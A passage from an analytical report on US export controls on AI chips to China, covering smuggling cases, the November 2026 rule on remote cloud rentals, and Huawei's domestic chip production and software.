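Faisal counts four US cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, involving about $974 million of chips and servers. Prosecutors have charged eleven people, and two have pleaded guilty. The $974 million presumably includes only the $510 million that prosecutors say reached China in the Supermicro case, since the whole case involves $2.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, from December 1, 2026, counts five cases.

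The largest recent arrest was in California, where the owner of a technology company is accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure in a scheme to sell restricted servers. This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

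| Case | Allegation | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees, US | $2.5 billion of servers sent to a front company | Indicted |
| Hao Global, US | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor, US | 400 A100s | Case unsealed November 2025 |
| Technology company owner, US | Over $300 million of servers | Arrested, October 2026 |
| Nvidia manager and eight others, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Charged August 2026 |
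| Three people in Singapore | Fraud involving $390 million of servers | Charged February 2025 |

Prosecutions come too late to recover many chips. In the Supermicro case, the indictment came long after BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company. BIS also has little money for this work. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS spent about $55 million a year enforcing all export controls.

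US officials have recently paid more attention to Nvidia itself, and have reportedly found gaps in its customer checks (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026). On November 17, 2026, fifteen security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). Several of them, including McGuire, had long argued for tighter controls. Nvidia's board announced a national security committee the same day.

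### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the biggest open case. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, buying at least $4.6 billion worth. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which US rules generally allowed. Investigators are examining whether it also sent some of the chips to China. C4ADS found that the company's ownership is convoluted and that its owners may have ties to China, but neither finding shows where the chips went.

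The US began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and American officials inspected the company in person with Singapore's authorities in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US government confirmed in mid-November 2026 that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation.

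About a week later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country would continue its own investigation, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and takes export controls seriously, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible count could settle whether 50,000 chips are missing, a claim that makes up a large part of the evidence behind Epoch's estimate.

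BIS changed its rules in November 2026, after reports about Megaspeed and similar companies. The new rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Nvidia has since reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. If the halt lasts, it should reduce smuggling along the best-documented route, but it can't affect chips already in China and may push smugglers toward other countries.

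### What smuggled chips can do

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and reported deals roughly fit this. One dealer sold $180 million of hardware for $230 million, and another sold $50 million of hardware for $103 million. A lab that pays double gets half as much computing power for its money. H200 server prices tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that smuggling was falling well short of demand.

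The chips tend to arrive in small lots. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. But a single smuggled order can be enough to train a strong model, if not one at the frontier. The largest order that CNAS describes was for 2,400 H100s, at $120 million. Those chips could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in about seven weeks, but they would need more than three years to complete the frontier-scale training run of 10^26 operations described earlier.

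Smuggled chips could in principle form bigger clusters, but no such cluster is publicly known, and prosecutors say the Supermicro servers reached China through a network of separate brokers. If Megaspeed's missing chips were all in one place and well connected, they would be more powerful than Huawei's data center at Horinger and could finish the frontier-scale run in under four weeks. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) compares the roughly 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

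Buyers who want a large cluster must either combine many small lots or risk drawing attention with a big order. The order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Combining lots can leave a buyer with different kinds of chips, and when these train one model together, the faster ones sit idle until the slower ones finish.

Smuggled chips are also harder to repair, because they come without the manufacturer's normal support. Large training runs break down often even with that support. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. A Chinese lab can buy spare servers or pay a local repair shop, but both add to the cost. Smuggled chips are probably most useful for inference, where a broken server affects only the users it was serving, and for experiments on small models, which need only a few servers at a time.

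There is little public evidence about which AI labs use smuggled chips. Researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Nvidia has never been allowed to sell Blackwell chips like the B200 to China, but a lab could have rented them in another country, so the signs don't show that the chips were smuggled.

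Most of the users who appear in documents are not AI labs. The 2,400 H100s were for an electrical appliance company. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Fifty-six chips are too few to affect the competition to build the best model, but the purchases matter because the controls also aim to keep advanced chips away from China's military.

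If Chinese developers could use smuggled chips as well as any others, then by the lag formula, the chips would have shortened China's lag by two to three months at Epoch's median estimate. The range is from about one month at the bottom of Epoch's interval to four to five at the top. Some of the chips went to companies and universities that don't build frontier models, so the effect on those models was probably smaller, unless a few leading labs got an unusually large share.

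## Renting US chips in data centers abroad

Until November 19, 2026, Chinese companies barred from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips could legally rent them in other countries. The most plausible estimates put these rentals at 670,000 to 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), equal to a third to a half of the computing power of all AI chips inside China. Large rentals now require a license from BIS, and data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get one.

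### Why renting was not an export

US export law covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country or pass from one foreign country to another. A customer in Beijing who rents a server in Malaysia receives none of these, because the chip stays in Malaysia and only the customer's data and results travel over the network. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 did not change that position.

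Alibaba could not build its own Blackwell data center in Malaysia without a US license, because US export rules apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. But a Malaysian or Japanese company could buy the chips and rent all of them to Alibaba.

Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could have stopped this earlier by attaching conditions to its chip export licenses. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration used that power. Tan suggests that they may have seen advantages in leaving the route open, because it gave Washington some view of what Chinese companies were doing, kept those companies as customers of American suppliers, and left a restriction that Washington could impose later.

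BIS has much less power over data centers inside the United States. Selling a chip to a company that operates there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

### Who rented Blackwell chips

Renting became more popular after the US cracked down on smuggling in late 2025, according to reporting by The Information summarized in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). Tan lists several large users. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

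Moonshot seems to have relied on renting more than most. Parekh reports that it got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and that this access was vital to training Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, a Blackwell product, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He said this broke US export rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

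Acquiring the servers would have broken the rules, but renting in Thailand was probably legal if the data center's owner had bought the chips lawfully for its own business. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the government's account includes both acquiring and renting.

Some of Moonshot's chips may have been in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained documents showing that the company had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips there, though Moonshot disputes the documents. With eight chips each, the servers would be equivalent to roughly 600 H100s and would need more than ten years to complete the frontier-scale run of 10^26 operations. Even if the documents are genuine, Moonshot could have done most of its training elsewhere.

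Moonshot was still looking for more chips just before the new rule. On November 6, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that it was seeking capacity from "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. Within days of the rule's announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips in Indonesia*. At the price Tencent agreed to pay, $150 million would have rented about 1,900 B200s, or 4,300 H100e, though the two contracts may differ in length. That is enough for experiments and smaller models but far too little for a frontier training run, so losing this deal matters less than losing the chips Moonshot was already renting.

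### How much Chinese companies rent

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives estimates from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The range is wide because the lower figure counts chips that Chinese companies are known to rent, while the upper figure counts chips that anyone could rent.

For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100e that chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds, which left about 16 million, and then subtracted the chips that US frontier labs use, which left 11 million. After King sorted through the buyers that Epoch AI's data group as "other", about 9 million remained. Chinese companies would have to rent every available chip in the world to reach that number.

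They almost certainly are not. At Tencent's price, 9 million H100e would cost over $300 billion, about as much as Nvidia earns from data centers worldwide in nine months. China would also have nearly as much computing power as the United States, and the formula would predict a lag of little more than a month.

The lower figure comes from news reports about particular deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's simulation gave about 1 million. Both could be too low, since companies have little reason to publicize such contracts, or too high if they include capacity that isn't running yet. A single contract can change the total a lot. SemiAnalysis has reported that ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer and that their biggest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, could grow to the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, or around 600,000 H100e.

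Only the cloud companies could provide better numbers, and they don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. King knows of none that report it to the US government either. In August 2026, a US agency was still trying to map the rentals, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

King calculates that 670,000 H100e would raise China's computing power by more than 60%, and that ChinaTalk's figure of 1 million would raise it by at least 80%. These percentages seem to leave smuggled chips out of China's existing stock. Compared with the roughly 2 million H100e inside China, 670,000 is an increase of about a third and 1 million an increase of about half. By the lag formula, rented chips would then have shortened China's lag by one and a half to two months.

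That average understates how useful rented chips are for training, because a lab that rents can get a large, well-connected cluster with the manufacturer's support, which smugglers rarely offer.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), puts conditions on the chips rather than declaring that renting is an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or moves it between or within foreign countries, needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. In US export law, "know" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

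"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. That is 758 H100s, or about 330 B200s. BIS adds up the chips in a single data center, or in several "linked" ones that share work as one system.

The threshold is low. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have let many countries import 790 million TPP each over three years, or roughly 50,000 H100s, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculated. The known deals are well above the new threshold:

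| Customer and location | Chips | H100e | Times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 34,500 | 45 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,300 | 7 |
| Moonshot, Indonesia (dropped) | About 1,900 B200s, at Tencent's price | 4,300 | 6 |

(The first two rows count every Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100e.)

The license requirement for rentals applies worldwide, so Moonshot cannot avoid it by renting in Europe instead of Indonesia. It also applies if a data center's owner buys chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese one. BIS has ruled out the usual exemption from US export law for foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

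The separate license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whoever the final customer is. The exemption for US companies extends to their foreign subsidiaries if the exporter files certain reports, but it does not cover renting to Chinese companies. Microsoft can send Blackwell chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but it needs one if it plans to rent more than the threshold amount to Alibaba.

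Data centers that were already over the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That wording reflects a legal difficulty, since the chips are already in place and many owners bought them when renting to Chinese companies was allowed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position on the legal status of these older arrangements contestable. The threat should still push any operator that expects to buy more Nvidia chips to comply, and nearly all of them do expect to.

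BIS will review applications case by case. If it approves most of them, Chinese companies will keep much of their access, and the US government will mainly gain information about who rents which chips.

### Gaps and enforcement

The biggest gap in the controls is that Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States, because this involves no export. Their American subsidiaries can even buy the chips. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the US. Little public information exists on how much they already do. They probably prefer other countries because US intelligence agencies can collect information more easily in the US, but some may accept that risk now that renting abroad requires a license.

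BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The exemption benefits ByteDance and Alibaba, which both run very large ones. The same chips can train a language model, and cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what their customers run. To enforce the limit, an operator would have to start checking how customers use the chips or rely on what they report.

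Chinese companies can also rent below the threshold. Ten unlinked data centers could each rent out 700 H100s without a license. One such site could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five and a half months, but it could not train a frontier model. Small sites are better suited to inference. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train their models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026).

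Some companies will break the rule outright. A firm with no visible ties to China can lease a cluster and let a Chinese lab use it, and Parekh lists such proxy leases among the options these labs have left. The leases are illegal because the rule covers indirect access, but someone has to detect them. BIS expects data centers and chip sellers to investigate who owns their customers, and Tan notes that the agency is already overstretched checking hardware shipments.

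Enforcement is easier against renting than against smuggling because the chips stay in a known building. The company that owns the building has a business to protect and can cut off a customer in minutes. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Large, long-running clusters of Blackwells will therefore be hard to hide, but many small rentals will probably continue.

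### Congress and the case against cloud controls

The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap inside the United States. It would expand the legal definition of an export to include remote access, giving BIS authority over both American and foreign data centers. A 2024 version passed the House but stalled in the Senate. A revised bill had passed the House by May 2026 and was still pending in mid-November. If enacted, it would not restrict anything until BIS wrote the regulations.

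Supporters of the rental ban argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use over the internet. They also think the rental ban gives Washington more leverage, because Beijing had less need for licensed H200s while its companies could rent better chips.

One objection to restricting these rentals is that US agencies can learn about Chinese AI by collecting data from American cloud providers, as Tan notes, but this is of limited help with Malaysian or Japanese providers, where much of the known renting took place. Another is that data centers in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips, though China doesn't yet have many to export. A stronger objection is that once Washington imposes this restriction, it has less left to threaten, and Chinese companies have another reason to buy from Huawei.

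Chinese retaliation is also a serious risk. When the US extended export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China limited rare earth exports, and the two countries then agreed to a one-year truce. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs.

### Beijing's response and the latest status

Reuters reported on November 12 that some Chinese companies were rushing to reserve capacity abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). They feared that the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just left his post as Nvidia's chief executive, would help the bill in Congress. BIS announced its rule four days after the Reuters report. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal, though officials had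 been studying the rentals since at least August. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS. It stayed in force after Huang returned to his post later in November.

On November 17 China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither statement named a specific measure. The warnings came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so they may have been partly a bargaining position.

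The rule has already affected the market. By December 5, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At Tencent's price, that would be about 360,000 H100e, more than half of King's lower estimate. The total probably includes many unbuilt clusters, so Chinese labs may have lost less working capacity than that.

Chips already on their way when the rule took effect can still be delivered until December 21. The more important date is February 17, when existing data centers must have a license or risk losing future supplies. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, China's lag would grow by one and a half to two months according to the lag formula, though the full effect on released models would take longer to appear. Beijing could make up for much of the loss by admitting the 600,000 H200s waiting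 in Hong Kong, which together have nearly as much computing power as Chinese companies rent, by King's lower estimate.

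## Chinese-made AI chips

Chinese companies will probably make about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI chips in 2026, roughly 5% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei would make 880,000 H100e and Nvidia 23 million. It also estimated that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Chinese chips already run many Chinese models, but most leading labs still prefer Nvidia's for training.

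### The designers

Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported, and about half were from Huawei, which calls its AI chips Ascend. Its nearest Chinese rival, Cambricon, shipped an estimated 142,000 that year (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). Alibaba designs its own AI chips through a subsidiary, T-Head, and Baidu through Kunlunxin.

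Chinese engineers can design fast chips. In 2022 the start-up Biren introduced the BR100, which was specified to perform slightly more 16-bit operations per second than Nvidia's H100. Biren needed TSMC to make the chip, and US export controls cut off production before it could sell in quantity, according to Blablová and Rahman.

| Chip | Year | H100e | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
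|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 0.38 | 64 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.76 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 | 3,400 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.3 | 288 | 8,000 |

The table compares speeds at 8 bits for the two 950s and at 16 bits for the other chips. Nvidia's advantage is larger at 4 bits, where the B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950. Surprisingly, Huawei's 2026 chips are slower than the 910C, probably because of the factory that makes them.

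### Making processors without the best machines

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet ones, whose light has too long a wavelength to print the finest patterns in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits a layer's pattern into several exposures, but each one takes time and adds another chance of error.

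SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030, because China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines before then.

Errors also limit the size of a processor. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies (separate pieces of silicon) without a defect is

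yield = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimeters with a yield of 70%, which implies a D of 0.26. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. With the same D, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones.

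A standard 300-millimeter wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, so it would supply about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Each 950 is a third slower, but the wafer would still provide more than twice as much computing power as one used for 910Cs. McGuire saw the drop in speed as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the 910C's dies. The yields in this example are consistent with that suspicion, but they also suggest that making the slower chip was a good decision.

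SMIC can probably make enough processors for the chips Huawei plans in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have advanced capacity of almost 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. Epoch's forecast for 2026 is roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At an illustrative yield of 25 chips per wafer, these would need about 43,000 wafers, less than a month's capacity. SMIC also makes phone processors on the same lines, but the margin is large.

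SMIC reported a total capacity of 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). That figure is measured in wafers of an older, smaller size and covers all kinds of chips. Advanced lines account for only about a tenth of it.

### The dies from TSMC

Huawei avoided SMIC's limits for a while by getting processors from TSMC. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made almost three million Ascend dies, although US rules barred it from making advanced chips for Huawei. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through the Chinese company Sophgo. Analysts uncovered the scheme when they took apart a Huawei chip and matched its processor to one TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the authorities. It says it followed the rules.

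According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC's 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Together these chips would provide 1.1 million H100e, considerably more than Epoch's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025. TSMC's failure to check one customer may therefore have weakened the controls more than smuggling did.

According to The Decoder, Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, and SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 for 2025. Much of this production relied on TSMC dies, so the totals are a poor measure of what SMIC could produce alone. Huawei still had to find memory for all these processors.

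### Memory

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, is only beginning to make HBM, and so is a smaller company, XMC. Huawei has relied mainly on its stockpile of Korean HBM. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026 and estimates Huawei's production for the year by the source of its memory:

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
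| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM goes into only about a seventh of this computing power, and even that estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch's figures for smuggled HBM are also weak, since they come from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and Epoch calls them highly speculative.

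Huawei is using the 950PR to get around the memory shortage. The chip's memory is probably close to the kind in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large amounts. The 950PR suits "prefill", the stage of inference when a model processes the user's prompt, because the model can process many of the prompt's tokens at once and so needs to read its weights from memory less often. The 950DT has faster memory for generating the answer one token at a time.

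SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it starts each month for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

Nvidia's chips also do 2.7 times as much work per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to reach nine in 2028. Multiplied by Nvidia's lead in memory supply, this gives Nvidia about 200 times the output Huawei gets from Chinese HBM in 2026 and a projected lead of about 100 times in 2028. More memory would therefore help Huawei less and less unless its processors also improved.

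Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which would cost more than $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

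### The Council on Foreign Relations projection

In December 2025 McGuire projected Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's, using assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei. The projection has held up well so far, though his assumptions about Huawei's production were less generous than he thought.

| Year | Huawei chips, McGuire | Share of Nvidia, McGuire | Huawei chips, Epoch AI | Share of Nvidia, Epoch AI |
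|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% | 800,000 | |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% | | About 1%, with Chinese HBM only |

McGuire's main estimate for 2025 was 400,000 Huawei AI chips, while the US Commerce Department had said 200,000. Huawei's revenue makes the Commerce figure hard to believe. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expects $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). If it had sold only 200,000 chips in 2025, their average price would have been $37,500, nearly the price of a much faster Nvidia B300.

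Revenue doesn't clearly support the 800,000 figure either. At about $16,000 per 910B, $7.5 billion in revenue equals about 470,000 chips. But Huawei also puts chips in its own data centers and may sell some for less, so 800,000 is possible.

Epoch AI's range for 2026 goes up to 6%. Its 1% figure for later years leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR. Those chips alone are equal to 1.6% of Nvidia's output in 2026, so McGuire's 2% for 2027 is still plausible if Huawei keeps making them.

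China's own production can't keep pace with the United States at these rates. If the 1.1 million H100e were its only new chips in 2026, computing capacity inside China would grow about 1.55-fold from roughly 2 million H100e, while world capacity grew 2.6-fold. The US advantage would rise from about seven to one to almost 12 to one, which would add two and a half to three months to China's lag under the lag formula.

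### Linking more chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, with 6,912 optical modules to carry data between them, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. On paper, it provides about 290 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's comparable system, with 72 B200-class chips in one rack, provides about 170.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips and was due in the last quarter of 2026. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at full speed, but Huawei can't do that across thousands of chips. It connects 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each group, and eight groups in the full system, so data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows the system.

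Some models need less link speed than one might expect. Many large models are a "mixture of experts", which contains many small networks and uses only a few for each token. Chips that hold different experts must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), calculates that V4-Pro can exchange this data while it computes, without being slowed down, if a chip has one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. By that rule, an Ascend 950DT would need about 160 gigabytes a second. It can send about 1,000 into the network, so even a badly congested SuperPoD might be fast enough.

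A more basic problem is that Huawei can't build many of these systems. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

Linking more chips also takes more power. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data center at Horinger has 170 megawatts of computing equipment for its 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Nvidia's B200 needs less than half as much for the same peak computing performance. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's figures for the CloudMatrix imply 1.9 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, close to the Horinger figure.

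Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the newer 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building, which will have Ascend 950s, comes to about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. The estimates may differ because the first covers inference, where the 950DT's fast memory helps, and the second covers peak calculation. China has enough electricity either way. At Horinger's rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts.

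### Replacing CUDA

Programmers use an AI chip through software that divides up the calculations and moves the data. Nvidia's is CUDA, which developers have used and improved since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out more than a decade later. Developers have complained of crashes and poor documentation, and Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their code, according to Blablová and Rahman.

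Better software can improve performance as much as a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing only the inference software on an Nvidia rack raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's Ascend 910C achieved 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the 76% suggested by its specifications.

Huawei has open-sourced much of CANN and designed the 950 to handle a programming style like CUDA's. Popular tools also support Ascend, but often through separate code. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running large models on Ascend, found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a common program for serving models, replaces substantial parts of the original. The Ascend version has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and these vary by release.

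### Which models Chinese chips have trained

A model reported to "use" Huawei chips may have been pretrained on them, post-trained on them, or trained entirely on Nvidia chips and then adapted to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Pretraining, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, is usually the hardest job for a cluster because thousands of chips must keep exchanging updates for weeks. Post-training comes afterward and includes reinforcement learning, so much of it is closer to inference.

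| Model | Chinese chips' role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| iFLYTEK Spark 3.5, 2024 | All training | Reported |
| Huawei Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | Training on about 6,000 Ascends | Technical report |
| DeepSeek R2 | Failed training run | Reported |
| Z.ai GLM-Image, 2026 | All training | Company statement |
| Z.ai GLM-5, 2026 | Inference | Company statement |
| DeepSeek V4, 2026 | Inference and some training, stage unknown | Company statements and news reports |
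| Meituan LongCat 2.0, 2026 | Training on more than 50,000 chips | Company's model report |

Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. Spark 3.5 was reportedly the first to be trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Huawei's Pangu models provide the best technical evidence. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a model with close to a trillion parameters (weights) that, by Huawei's account, performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1. Huawei's engineers raised the share of the chips' peak speed that went into useful calculation from 18.9% to 30%, not far below the 40% a lab might get from H100s. But the cluster was small by frontier standards. At 1.46 million tokens a second, it would have taken about nine months to process 35 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a large model in 2026.

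DeepSeek had less success with Ascend in 2025. It tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Its experience suggests it was hard for anyone else to match the results of Huawei's engineers, who knew their own model and chips well.

Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but neither that report nor Huawei's statement specifies the stage. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the method for hiding traffic between experts sped up inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times in tests on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how another team post-trained V4 models on an Ascend system, adjusting all their weights.

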